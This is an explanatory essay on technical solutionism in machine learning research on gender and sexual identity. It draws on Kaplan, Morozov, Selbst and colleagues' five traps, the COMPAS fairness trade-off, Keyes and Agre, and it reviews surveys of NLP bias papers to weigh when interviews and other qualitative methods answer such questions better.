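# Technical solutionism in machine learning research, and when qualitative methods suit questions about identity better

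## What is technical solutionism, and what makes identity hard to study?

Technical solutionism is the habit of treating a problem or question as one for technology without first asking whether technology suits it. In research, it means choosing software that classifies, counts or models data because it is familiar, then working out what they might learn from it. Critics often accuse researchers of this when they study gender, sexuality, race or other identities using natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that analyses or produces human language. Many of these critics think qualitative methods, which interpret what people say, do and write in context, would answer questions about identity better.

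Suppose a researcher wants to know why some nonbinary people (people who are neither simply women nor simply men) keep their gender to themselves at work. She could train a model to sort a million public posts by the writer's gender, or she could talk to thirty people. Sorting posts would not show her their reasons, however many posts she collected, and people who keep quiet about their gender at work may well do the same online.

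### From the technological fix to solutionism

The idea behind technical solutionism is older than the term. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, dates the phrase "technological fix" to 1965 and credits it to Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research. Weinberg (1966) made the case for such fixes in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* He thought social problems were hard to solve because many people had to be persuaded to behave differently, whereas a technological fix could work without changing their motives. For example, a woman can decide once to use an intrauterine device instead of deciding every day to take a contraceptive pill, and a safer car protects drunk drivers even when campaigns have failed to change their behaviour. Weinberg rated weapons technologists above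 religious leaders as makers of peace, but he conceded that fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. He wrote that technology "will never replace social engineering", though it could buy time.

In an aside that matters for research methods, Weinberg observed that having a neat technological solution helps people focus on the problem it solves. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about an energy shortage if they had not had nuclear power to offer. He did not mean this as a criticism, but it describes how the tools people have can determine which problems they work on. He reasoned similarly at the end of the essay, where he urged the government to turn its great laboratories to social problems because it already had them, even though their orientation was technical.

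The philosopher Abraham Kaplan had already named this pattern the law of the instrument in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), where he wrote that a small boy with a hammer finds that everything he meets needs pounding. His example was the selection of trainee pilots. One psychologist will interview the candidates in depth, another will give them projective tests (in which people interpret ambiguous images), and another will run statistics on questionnaires. The earliest version found by Quote Investigator, a website that traces the origins of sayings, is in a February 1962 speech, in which Kaplan told education researchers that having a method handy, or having trained in it, does not ensure that it fits the problem.

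That list includes the interviewer, so Kaplan's law applies to qualitative researchers too. An ethnographer who uses fieldwork for every question illustrates it as well as any programmer does. Kaplan did not think this tendency was wholly bad. He thought someone with an idea should push it as far as it will go and let others rein it in. But he objected when researchers refused to call any technique but their own scientific.

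Computers entered the argument almost at once. In a 1963 passage that Quote Investigator reproduces, the psychologist Silvan Tomkins warned that a researcher with a computer, which has storage capacity but no feelings, will tend to study remembering and problem solving rather than loving and hating. In the same book, the psychiatrist Kenneth Mark Colby granted that the computer program might be the current hammer but said that it "must be tried", since nobody can judge its worth by speculation alone. That is still a good reply to anyone who rejects computational methods wholesale. But a trial needs something to check the result against, and much of the difficulty in studying identity is finding it.

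Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, brought the word "solutionism" into the discussion of digital technology. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, a 2013 interview, he told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll that he found the word while reading about urban planning. Architects and planners used it for monumental, narrow answers to tangled and contested problems. In *To Save Everything, Click Here*, Morozov (2013) applied it to Silicon Valley's way of recasting social situations as neat problems with computable solutions. He borrowed the design theorist Michael Dobbins's complaint that solutionists reach "for the answer before the questions have been fully asked".

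He insisted that solutionism means more than having a hammer and treating everything as a nail. He argued that often there is no problem to solve. Inefficiency or ambiguity may be useful, and people want to remove it merely because a new tool lets them. This applies to identity too. A profile that leaves the writer's gender unclear is incomplete only to someone who needs to record gender, and the writer may have left it unclear on purpose.

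Schüll challenged Morozov's method. He had criticised the Quantified Self movement, whose members track their own lives in numbers, based on its manifestos and media reports. She had spent time with the members and found people who used the numbers to tell stories about themselves and who kept questioning what they tracked. Morozov agreed that doing the same would have given him a subtler account, but replied that understanding the movement had not been his goal. Schüll's criticism is fair. It does not invalidate the concept of solutionism, but it suggests that anyone who calls a body of research solutionist should first look closely at what the researchers did.

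### A needless product and an unsuitable method

People use "solutionism" for two different complaints. Morozov's is mostly about products, such as an app that nobody needed or one that crowds out a slower and better reform. Kaplan's is about choosing a research method that cannot answer the question, which can happen even in a study that leads to no product. For example, an advertiser may make good money from software that guesses customers' gender from their first names, even if some guesses are wrong, but a sociologist cannot use it to learn what being a woman means to any of those customers.

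The two complaints also need different evidence. To show that a product is needless or harmful, a critic has to look at what happens when people use it. A method is unsuitable when the data don't fit the question, which a careful reader can often see before researchers collect any data. In research on identity, the complaint about method comes first, because a study that cannot answer its question gives nobody a reason to build anything on its results.

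### What a text classifier does

Much NLP work on identity relies on a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. The researcher picks the categories, say "woman" and "man", and people assign one to each of several thousand texts. Machine learning software then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its outputs match these labels as often as possible. The trained classifier can then label new texts, usually with a score for each label. To test it, the researcher holds back some of the labelled texts from training and counts how often the classifier's output matches their labels. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can do the same job from written instructions with few or no examples, but the researcher still has to supply the categories and needs labelled texts to check the output.

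The classifier can therefore return only a category on the list. If the options are "woman" and "man", it classifies every nonbinary writer as one or the other. An accuracy of 90% means that the classifier agrees with the labels in nine cases out of ten, whether or not those labels are correct. If annotators produced the labels by guessing each writer's gender from a photograph, the classifier reproduces their guesses.

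Researchers do not always check this. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) include a "Solutionism Trap" among five common errors in research on fair machine learning. They also observe that data scientists usually take the choice of data and labels as given, although it often depends on what data they could get. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) found, for example, that some studies of how well software infers gender from names treated annotators' opinions as the truth about a person's gender. That would be fine in a study of how others perceive gender, but these studies were not about perception.

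### Turning gender into data

Researchers cannot record gender directly, so they need an operationalisation, a rule that turns a concept into something they can record. They might ask each participant and record the answer, or look up each first name in a country's birth records and record the sex most common for that name. The second rule relies on a proxy, something observable that stands in for what the researcher wants to know. Proxies are understandably tempting because researchers cannot survey dead authors, and most of the people behind a million social media accounts will not fill in a questionnaire.

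Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept the researcher has in mind. The US National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) says that questions should measure what they claim to measure. Existing surveys often fail to do this because they ask a single question that mixes sex with gender. Inferring gender from names can also be unreliable. Gautam and colleagues give the example of Andrea, a name parents tend to give to boys in Italy and to girls in Germany, so the inference gives opposite answers depending on which country's records the researcher used. Error rates for this kind of inference differ widely between tools and between groups of people.

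Better records would not be enough to make a study valid, because validity also depends on what the researcher means by gender. Gautam and colleagues discuss Mohammad's 2020 analysis of the NLP literature, which used authors' names to study gender in both authorship and citation. The authorship question concerns authors' own gender, while the citation question concerns what other researchers assume about an author, often having seen only the name. A name can be decent evidence of that assumption even when it is poor evidence of the author's gender. However, many less common names give strangers little basis for an assumption.

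### Four meanings of identity

In a study, "identity" can refer to at least four things, which Gautam and colleagues say "could differ and are frequently conflated". As a hypothetical example, Andrea Conti grew up in Turin and now works for an insurance company in Munich.

| Meaning | What it refers to | In Andrea's case | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | A person's own statement of who they are | Nonbinary | With Andrea |
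| Perceived identity | The group that others take the person to belong to | A woman, to German clients who know only the name; a man, to colleagues in the office | With the clients and colleagues |
| Expression | How the person presents through clothes, manner, speech or writing | A suit and a short beard at work, a dress and nail varnish at weekends | In what an observer can see or hear, and where |
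| Socialisation | The norms and expectations the person learned from others | Parents and teachers brought Andrea up as a boy | In Andrea's history |

All the rows are true at once, but a data set with one column for gender has room for only one entry per person. Applied to German records, the name rule would give "woman", which matches what the clients think but is wrong about Andrea. That entry is the right one if the researcher wants to know whether clients trust advice less when they believe a woman wrote it. If she wants to know whether nonbinary employees earn less, it puts Andrea in the wrong group, and she can't detect the error from the data.

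Social scientists faced this problem long before NLP researchers did. *What is gender, anyway* (2020), a review of ways to operationalise gender, notes that most quantitative studies record a choice between woman and man and rarely define what they mean by gender. It advises researchers to work out which facet of gender matters to their research question. The National Academies likewise want each survey question to make clear which component it measures.

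Hagen, Miratrix and Gajos (2025), in *Toward Accounting for the Effects of Gender Socialization in Quantitative Research*, give evidence that the difference can be large enough to matter in practice. They repeated three tests on which men and women reliably score differently: reading feelings from pictures of eyes (248,256 participants), rotating shapes in the mind (7,723) and a spatial memory task (7,730). They also gave participants seven items from a questionnaire on conformity to masculine norms, and estimated how much of the gap between men and women was statistically mediated by the answers. It was more than half for the eyes test and the memory task, but the effect was small for mental rotation.

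So a study that recorded only "man" or "woman" would have attributed to that category a good deal of variation in the scores that is associated with attitudes, which differ between countries and generations. However, the seven items measure an adult's present attitudes, which are themselves a proxy for upbringing, and this kind of analysis cannot show that upbringing caused the scores. The items also related to the scores differently among nonbinary participants, and Hagen and colleagues leave open which instrument would work for everyone.

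These difficulties extend beyond gender. The race a person chooses on a census form can differ from the race a stranger would assign to them, and Gautam and colleagues cite work in which different ways of operationalising race led to entirely different conclusions. The categories themselves shift with politics and culture, and people change their names when they marry, migrate or transition.

To follow Colby's advice to try the program and see, a researcher who infers how people identify themselves has to ask them, because there is no other check. Without their answers, as Gautam and colleagues point out, nobody can say how often an inference is wrong. She can ask a sample, measure the error there and infer the rest, but the error rate holds only for people like those in the sample. Answers from people who write English-language social science articles, most of them in the United States,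 don't show how often inferences about the users of a website in India would be wrong.

Researchers can also ask people for more than a value to enter in a column. In an interview, a researcher asks open questions and follows up on the answers, so Andrea could explain why they have never used the word "nonbinary" with the clients. A case study examines one person, group or setting closely, using several kinds of evidence. It could examine the Munich office through its staff, forms and dress code. In participatory methods, the people being studied help to set the question, make the data or judge the results, so Andrea might object to a two-item label list before anyone had labelled any texts.

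## Why might a machine learning model be the wrong place to start with a social question?

Selbst and colleagues make one of the most detailed arguments against starting with a model, though it concerns courts rather than identity. They address researchers in fair machine learning, who try to keep software from treating some groups worse than others. Their main example is pretrial risk assessment in the United States. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or keep them in jail until trial. Risk assessment software gives the judge a score for how likely the defendant is to miss a court hearing and, in some versions, to commit a crime before the trial.

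They argue from cases like this one and from earlier work in science and technology studies (the field that examines how technology and society affect each other), not from an experiment.

### Abstraction and the five traps

Computer science students learn early to treat a system as a black box, describing only its inputs, its outputs and how the outputs depend on the inputs. Selbst and colleagues accept that computing needs this kind of abstraction, but they object to treating fairness as a property of the black box. A court or a company's hiring process can be fair or unfair, and the software is only one part of either. Each of the five traps they describe is a way of overlooking something outside the box.

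The framing trap is modeling only part of the system that has to be fair. A designer might guarantee that, at certain score thresholds, the difference in treatment between Black and white defendants stays below a given level. The guarantee depends on judges following the scores, and research on courts has found that they do so inconsistently. If a judge overrides recommendations of release more often when the defendant is Black, the difference in treatment grows without any change to the software.

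The portability trap comes from reusing code. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages this because predicting who will miss a court hearing and predicting who will default on a loan look like the same task. But assumptions that suit a bank may not suit a court, and even two courts may have different local concerns about fairness. Techniques for adapting a model to new data treat the difference between two settings as a change in the statistics of inputs and labels, which leaves out most of what differs.

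The formalism trap means replacing a social concept with a formula. The standard example is COMPAS, a score used in US courts to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that the score was equally accurate for both groups. Lindsay Weinberg explains in *Rethinking Fairness* (2022) that COMPAS could not meet both standards of fairness because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

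| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants with a new arrest | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk labels | 40 | 16 |
| High-risk labels that proved right | 30 of 40 (75%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| New arrests that the score predicted | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| False alarms among people with no new arrest | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, yet a person who is not arrested again is four times as likely to have been labelled high-risk in group A. Equalising the false alarms would mean giving up one of the other two equalities. Mathematics can establish that this choice exists, but not which option is right. Selbst and colleagues think that depends on the setting, because a weak applicant who gets through a CV screen only wastes an interview, while a wrong high-risk label can keep someone in jail.

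They also doubt that any formula could fully define fairness. An employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, but may lawfully fire her for another reason, even though the outcome is the same. Fairness therefore depends partly on procedure, and also on context. People disagree about it politically, so anyone who writes one definition into code is taking a side in that disagreement.

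The ripple effect trap is to forget that people react to a new tool. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resent it. If the score measures dangerousness, they may start to give less weight to rehabilitation. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a person's friends had ever been arrested, and a defendant who sees the point of that question has a reason to lie. A new local government could also take a tool meant to reduce the jail population and use it to keep people in jail.

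Even a careful team falls into the solutionism trap if it starts with the software. It can go on to account for the judge, the local court and the defendants' reactions, and so avoid much of the trouble above, but each of those steps assumes that the software should exist, so the team never questions that. Selbst and colleagues would start with the goal, which they take to be holding fewer people in jail before trial. A risk score might serve that goal, but so might releasing people charged with nonviolent crimes by default, which requires no prediction. They don't rule out the score, since a designer may conclude that it is the best option, or the law may require one. They recommend working through the traps in reverse order, starting with this one.

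### When a more detailed model does not help

Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which they think a model can't be fixed by adding what it leaves out. In the first, people contest a concept politically or its meaning is shifting, but a model needs a fixed definition. In the second, an adequate model would need more computation or more observation than anyone could manage. One of their examples is predicting how politics will change. They argue that with so little to go on, an approximation is as likely to make matters worse as better.

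The claim about contested concepts seems too strong. Programmers can revise code, just as legislatures revise laws that contain definitions. Selbst and colleagues partly concede this when they ask designers to keep their value judgments visible so that others can rework the tool when the social context changes. But somebody still has to notice the change and have the authority to act on it.

The argument about intractability includes no way to tell an impossible model from a difficult one, and no measurements to support "as likely to make things worse". The amount of computation researchers can afford also keeps growing, but more computation does not supply observations that nobody made. For research on identity, missing observations are a more serious problem than limited computation.

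### From building a tool to choosing a method

Much of the argument about what to build also applies, though unevenly, to researchers who study identity, even if most of them are not building anything for a court.

The framing trap applies here almost unchanged. Suppose a researcher uses public posts to study how gay men talk about marriage. Her results depend on which men feel safe posting and which posts the moderators delete, as well as on her classifier. Even if the classifier matched its labels perfectly, she would learn only about the men whose posts survived. The portability trap applies too, since words for identities change. *Queer NLP*, a 2026 survey by Weber, Wang and colleagues of research on language technology and LGBTQIA+ people, gives the example of "transvestite", once an inoffensive or clinical term, which has since acquired negative associations. Software trained on recent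 posts could easily mistake a neutral sentence in an old letter for an insult.

The formalism trap is a bigger problem for a court than for a researcher. A court needs one rule because a judge has to either release the defendant or not. A researcher can count bisexual people by what they call themselves, whom they have slept with and whom they find attractive, and publish all three numbers. Large differences between the numbers would be a finding about the concept of bisexuality.

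A study's ripple effects vary most from case to case. A study of dead novelists will not change how they wrote, but a study can also amount to releasing a tool. In 2017, for example, Kosinski and Wang trained software to tell gay people from straight people in photographs from a dating site. Shah (2023), in *I spy, with my little AI*, objects that they had built something others could use to detect queer people.

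A social question can be intractable for a machine learning model simply because the data do not contain the answer. For example, public posts do not contain the reasons why some nonbinary people keep quiet at work, so a better model of those posts will not reveal those reasons.

The argument is weaker for research than for courts. If a city drops its risk score, judges go on deciding cases as they did before, but a researcher who drops her classifier has to find another method, which may reach far fewer people. Selbst and colleagues give her a good reason to consider the alternatives before committing to a classifier, but they do not show that the alternatives will do better.

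### Keyes's case against data science

Os Keyes makes a much stronger claim. The Seattle Non-Binary Collective had asked Keyes to talk about how trans and nonbinary people could get involved in data science, and Keyes answered that data science was "a profound threat to queer existences". In *Counting the Countless*, a 2019 essay in the magazine Real Life, they explain why. ("Queer" here covers people whose sexuality or gender departs from what their society treats as normal.)

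The essay begins with what Keyes sees as essential to trans lives. Being trans has no fixed definition or test. It depends on context, can change, and is a matter of autonomy, the freedom to set one's own path. Administrative systems work the opposite way. Keyes describes a trans person who wants to change the name on a phone account. The company requires a legal ID, the government requires proof that the person is "officially" trans, and the doctor who could supply that proof requires particular symptoms. By the end, several organisations hold a permanent record that this person is trans.

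Keyes sees data science as an extension of such systems, and defines it as the quantitative analysis of large amounts of data for the purpose of making decisions. Their best example is a survey that lets people describe their gender in a free-text box. The box looks inclusive, but the analyst has to group the answers to compare them with anything else. They must decide whether "bigender" and "nonbinary" belong together, and whether trans women go with women or in a group of their own. Any grouping starts to remove the distinctions that respondents made.

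Keyes also argues that data scientists respond to criticism only by collecting more data, and that reform makes things worse. When the researcher Joy Buolamwini found that gender-recognition software did badly on dark-skinned women, the proposed remedy was more diverse training data. Keyes replies that gender-recognition software harms trans people however well it works, and that improving face recognition for Black people mainly helps the police forces that already target them.

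According to the magazine Logic, early gender identity clinics, many of them at university hospitals, recorded large amounts of quantitative data to establish whether medical treatment helped trans people. This turned patients' lives into numbers that doctors, rather than the patients, could speak for. Weber and colleagues report something similar in present-day NLP, where all the papers in their survey that specifically study queerness rely on lists of sexual and gender identities.

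Still, Keyes's argument about surveillance concerns systems that make decisions about people, and much research, such as a historian's count of pronouns in Victorian novels, involves no such decisions. The essay's other argument, about grouping, applies to all counting, with or without a computer. How much it matters depends on whether the researcher keeps the original answers, reports how she grouped them and checks whether another grouping would change the result.

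Being left out of the data can also hurt people. Co-liberative Computing, summarising Kevin Guyan's book *Queer Data*, notes that LGBTQ people may describe their experiences repeatedly without seeing any change, but that turning those experiences into data can make institutions acknowledge problems they would otherwise miss. The research institute Data & Society says that data systems have long made queer people invisible, but that becoming visible exposes them to surveillance and data breaches. Which danger is greater depends on who holds the data and what the law allows them to do with it.

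### Can researchers rework the methods?

Keyes and Shah are closer than Weber and colleagues suggest. Weber and colleagues cite Keyes for the view that data science is "entirely incompatible with queerness" and contrast this with Shah, whom they present as wanting to rework the methods. But Keyes criticises data science "as currently constituted", and ends the essay by calling for a "radical data science" that would preserve context and would not punish people for staying out. Keyes admits not knowing how to get there, but has since joined in attempts at improvement through Gautam and colleagues' paper on names, as a co-author, and through a Scientific American article on how census data put trans children at risk. The article appeared with a call for the Census Bureau to anonymise its data better.

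Shah thinks correcting how people use AI may be as futile as trying to "de-weaponise a gun", and wants to change what the systems are made of. Shah's chapter makes three proposals, which Shah calls speculative.

One of Shah's proposals is to value information because many people created it together, instead of tracing it to a single well-connected source. Shah is criticizing a model of how networks grow, in which points that already have many links attract more. Ordinary text classifiers don't model network growth, so the proposal is more relevant to social media than to most NLP research on identity.

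Shah also wants systems to accept gaps by not making decisions when data are missing. The usual response is to collect more data or guess from whatever is nearest. Shah's proposal is the most practical of the three, since a researcher can let a classifier return no label and can treat a blank answer about gender as an answer. Weber and colleagues describe such refusals, including declining to state a gender on a form and writing ambiguously on purpose. They add that refusal is hard to publish about in NLP because it is by definition hard to detect and annotate.

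The last proposal is to give up fidelity, meaning faithfulness to the data set, in favour of "promiscuous" systems whose connections suggest a possible future instead of describing the present. That might make good art, but it is a poor rule for a researcher who wants to know how many trans people avoid going to the doctor. A similar idea is useful in literary research, though. *Subversive Characters and Stereotyping Readers* (2024) uses software that infers characters' relationships from their dialogue to look for pairs who talk like a couple but are not one. It studies this mismatch between the story and the dialogue, which an engineer might treat as an error.

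Others state the conflict more mildly than Keyes. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) describes machine learning as "in tension with queerness" because it sorts complex concepts into narrow categories. The organisation Queer in AI surveys its own community, and in *Queer In AI* (2023) its organisers describe this as an attempt to "reclaim data science as a tool for justice". The organisation's earlier paper, *Rebuilding Trust* (2021), rejects software that detects sexuality, however many queer people help to design it, because it relies on the false premise that strangers can read a person's sexuality from the outside. Judging each project by its premise seems better than judging data science as a whole, since the community surveys are also data science but don't rely on that premise.

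### Agre's critical technical practice

Long before this debate, the computer scientist Philip Agre tried to reform a technical field from within. He took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1988, after research at its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) recalls colleagues who dismissed philosophy as a failed project and the social sciences as sterile because these fields lacked AI's precise methods. He still credits them with building programs far more sophisticated than any earlier mechanical account of the mind. They expected each program to prove inadequate eventually and valued it for the problems it revealed.

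*Two cultures of interdisciplinarity* (Blackwell, 2025) explains that a programmer can name part of a program "thinking" or "reasoning" without changing what the program does. Blackwell was troubled by how researchers described their programs, using such names to support philosophical claims in their papers. The same thing can happen with identity. If a program looks up first names in birth records and writes the result in a column headed "gender", readers will probably believe the heading, even though it has no effect on the result.

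Agre's remedy was a "critical technical practice", in which researchers reflect critically on technical work as part of doing it. Slow News' *Critical Technical Practice and Democracy* (2017) summarises his diagnosis that when programs failed, AI researchers looked for technical causes and did not suspect their ideas about intelligence. Similarly, if a classifier often mislabels nonbinary writers, an engineer may conclude that it needs more examples of their writing. Under Agre's approach, she would also ask whether people's writing reveals their gender at all, and in which sense of the word, because more examples will not help if it doesn't.

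This is a weaker demand than Keyes's, since researchers can still build the model as long as they treat its failures as evidence against their assumptions. It also leaves Keyes's worry about power largely unaddressed, because a team could reflect deeply on its categories and still produce software that outs people.

Agre thought the work would require a split identity, with "one foot planted in the craft work of design" and the other in critique. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, judges that Agre's lasting contribution, more than any system he proposed, was to press technical people to reflect in this way. Blackwell, a former AI engineer, reports that researchers in human–computer interaction have widely adopted the idea, but suspects it may be unrealistic for one person to be both maker and critic. The alternative is collaboration, but one discipline may end up merely serving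 the other. For example, a sociologist who joins after the team has chosen its labels can do little except comment on them.

### Objections to the charge of solutionism

Defenders of computational methods can point out that people are biased too. Selbst and colleagues agree that the judgments probation officers and judges make without software are full of potential for bias, and they want designers to compare a proposed tool with the existing human process. Human bias is a good reason not to reject a model merely because it makes mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model makes fewer. Researchers can test this fairly by applying both methods to the same question and comparing what each gets wrong. The comparison should take into account that a program will repeat a mistake whenever it receives the same input, while two interviewers may disagree.

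Every method simplifies. An interviewer chooses whom to talk to and which answers to follow up, then reduces hours of speech to a few themes. She faces Keyes's problem of grouping as soon as she decides whether two people mean the same thing by "queer". But simplifications differ in when they happen and whether anyone can undo them. A participant can reject the interviewer's category during the conversation, and a good interviewer will then change it, while somebody whose posts are in a data set usually has no such chance. This advantage depends on the interviewer listening, and she loses it if she reads out a fixed list of options.

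A more technical objection, which is correct, is that researchers can measure a contested concept once they define it. They can count the people who tick "bisexual" on a form without settling what bisexuality is. This limits what follows from the formalism trap. Selbst and colleagues say that avoiding the trap does not necessarily mean rejecting mathematics, because different definitions can serve different groups' needs. But researchers often skip the definition. Hobbs (2025) examined 55 articles that measure bias about sexuality in NLP and found that most did not clearly define sexuality. Even with a clear definition, counts are hard to interpret when the word itself is changing. If twice as many people tick the box ten years later, the count alone cannot show whether more people are bisexual or more people are willing to use the word.

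The charge of "solutionism" can be made in a way that no study could answer. If using a computer proves that a researcher started from the tool, and improving the method proves that she is supporting a bad system, nothing she does could count in her favour. Keyes's argument against reform comes close to this, as does any attempt to condemn a study because of its field's reputation. Selbst and colleagues avoid it by saying that most individual papers in fair machine learning are excellent on their own terms, and by allowing that a designer may consider the alternatives and still choose the software. The amount of criticism doesn't show whether the charge is fair either. Lindsay Weinberg found technological solutionism among nine major themes in 58 works, but she had selected works that present themselves as critiques, so her survey shows what critics say, not how often they are right.

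Agre proposed judging a project by how rigorously and perceptively its researchers struggle with the difficulties built into its design, whether or not the critic shares its assumptions. For a classifier that infers gender from names, one difficulty is people whose names suggest the wrong gender. A researcher who asked a sample of them their gender, reported the classifier's errors and narrowed her conclusions to fit could defend her study by this standard, even if she had the classifier before she had the question.

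## How often does published research on identity start from the tool?

Surveys of this literature do not count solutionism directly, because a published paper seldom records whether its authors started with the software or the question. They cover dozens or hundreds of papers and record details that a reader can check, such as whether the authors define the identity they study and whether anyone from the group concerned took part. The counts give good reason to think that existing data and software shape much of this research. They do not show what share of it is solutionist, partly because most of the papers are about language software rather than people.

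### Research on queer people and NLP

Weber and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers from the main NLP conferences and workshops, for ten terms such as "lesbian", "transgender" and "queer". The search returned 3,864 entries, including many duplicates and some papers by people surnamed Gay. The team sorted these by hand and kept 55. They then added 19 papers from a 2025 conference held after the search, and others they knew of or found elsewhere, for a total of 86. They excluded papers that merely list sexuality among many demographic categories.

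One person read each paper and recorded its topic, methods and languages, and whether the people concerned took part. A second person repeated this for 11 randomly chosen papers. The two agreed about 90% of the time on the survey's main themes, and always agreed on languages. For the other themes, the team calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.79 for whether the people concerned took part and 0.62 for whether a paper considered how identities such as race and sexuality combine. Those scores are decent, but with only 11 papers, one different answer could have changed them noticeably.

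English appears in 66 of the 86 papers, and German, the next most common language, in 15. Most of the papers give the effect on queer people as a reason for the research, but very few involved queer people in developing or evaluating the methods. Only 3 of the 15 papers on detecting hate speech and other toxic language did so. Participation is especially useful in this area because the software often flags queer slang and reclaimed slurs. Someone who uses those words can recognise a friendly insult that an outsider would label as abuse.

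Some of the projects in the survey look like solutionism in Morozov's sense. In 2017, one team built a chatbot to inform young queer people about HIV. They assembled 3,000 question-and-answer pairs and put the chatbot on Facebook Messenger, but did not analyse whether it reached its intended users. A recurring speech recognition competition in India covers under-represented groups, including transgender people, but none of the resulting papers discusses gender.

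Weber and colleagues conclude that researchers often choose topics and methods to suit what current models can easily do. Pronouns are the subject of 25 papers. A common method is the template, a sentence with a blank that researchers fill with different identity terms. They might give a language model "The gay man worked as" and "The straight man worked as", then compare how respectful the continuations are. Templates are easy to make, and changing only one word makes the comparison controlled. But people rarely write "straight man" unless they are drawing a contrast, so the unusual phrasing may account for part of any difference in the continuations.

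This conclusion is an interpretation, since the team did not ask researchers why they chose their topics. The pronoun papers are weak evidence for it, because nonbinary people have good reasons to care whether software gets pronouns right. The templates are better evidence, because a researcher who began by wondering how chatbots treat gay users would probably want to see real conversations too. Some newer work begins with the people concerned. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for example, draws its test sentences from a survey of more than 100 German-speaking queer people.

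### Mismatched methods and undefined concepts

Kaplan's complaint about unsuitable methods fits much of the research on bias, which here means roughly that software treats or portrays some groups worse than others. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) compared the motives stated in 146 papers with what the papers measured. Thirty papers gave the unfair distribution of things like jobs and credit as a concern, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The mismatch was especially common in work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Researchers would find a stereotype in the embeddings and warn about its effect on software such as CV filters, without measuring that effect. A study of embeddings cannot show who loses a job, but the stereotype may still be worth studying, and Blodgett and colleagues think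 demeaning portrayals are harmful in themselves.

Other surveys looked at definitions. *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) reviews 126 papers collected in 2020 and a random 50 of those found in 2021. *Theories of “Sexuality” in Natural Language Processing Bias Research* (Hobbs, 2025) uses a similar method for sexuality. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviews 189 papers from ten years of major AI and NLP conferences.

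| Survey | Concept | Papers read | Papers with no clear definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devinney and colleagues, papers collected in 2020 | Gender | 126 | 69 (55%) |
| Devinney and colleagues, papers collected in 2021 | Gender | 50 | 26 (52%) |
| Hobbs | Sexuality | 55 | 41 (75%) |
| Ghosh and Wilson | Bias | 189 | 155 (82%) |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because Ghosh and Wilson did not accept a purely mathematical definition of bias. Of the 155 papers they reviewed, 94 treated bias as a score on some metric. One paper, for example, measured gender bias in image search as the difference in the number of images of each gender. Readers know what the researchers counted, but they still need to know why an unequal count is unfair and how anyone decided which images showed women.

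Some researchers say that their method determined the categories, which is better evidence that a study started from the tool than a missing definition. A missing definition alone does not prove it. Hobbs quotes a team that acknowledged sexuality is a spectrum but compared only "straight" and "gay", because its method worked with pairs of groups. Another team dropped the word "queer" because it belonged under both gender and sexual orientation, which were separate headings in the design. Devinney and colleagues quote researchers who assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets", and others whose method relied on "he" and "she" and could not easily handle singular "they".

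The categories in these cases are typical. Devinney and colleagues read two groups of papers, and 118 of 126 in one group and 41 of 50 in the other considered only men and women. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that most of 304 papers on gender bias treat gender as binary. For sexuality, 40 of the 55 papers in Hobbs's survey relied on a fixed list of identity words. Six acknowledged that sexuality is a spectrum or hard to quantify, but none of the six used a method that went beyond identity words.

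Forcing identities into pairs can also produce nonsense. One data set in the same survey pairs sentences about a disadvantaged group with sentences about an advantaged one, and in one pair the counterpart of "lesbians" is "white".

### When a question needs no participants

Researchers who want to know whether a language model has learned a prejudice have to test the model. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) began with the philosopher Judith Butler's argument that language helps create gender categories. They used this argument to derive requirements for language models, including that a model should not equate gender with biological sex. They then gave 16 models openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and calculated the probability each model assigned to continuations such as "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary". Most of the models associated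 gender closely with sex, and the larger ones did so more strongly. Interviews could not have shown this, though they might help show whether the association hurts anyone.

The same is true of some questions about public language. Weber and colleagues describe a study of Twitter and Reddit in which gender-neutral words such as "partner" and "spouse" became steadily more common. Counting the words requires no participants. But the study also reports that heterosexual users were among the fastest to adopt them, a claim that depends on knowing the users' sexuality.

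A low rate of participation therefore reflects both papers that should have involved people and papers that didn't need to. The rate may also miss some involvement, since researchers can leave an informal consultation out of a short conference paper, or belong to the group they study without saying so. To find the studies whose methods don't suit their questions, someone would have to compare the two in each paper, as Blodgett and colleagues did for motives and measurements.

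The surveys also cover little of the research that uses NLP to answer social questions. Blodgett and colleagues excluded papers that use bias in NLP systems to measure prejudice in society, and Ghosh and Wilson excluded work that uses language models to analyse fairy tales. A sociologist who classifies a million posts may well publish in a journal that none of these teams searched, so their percentages should not be applied to sociology.

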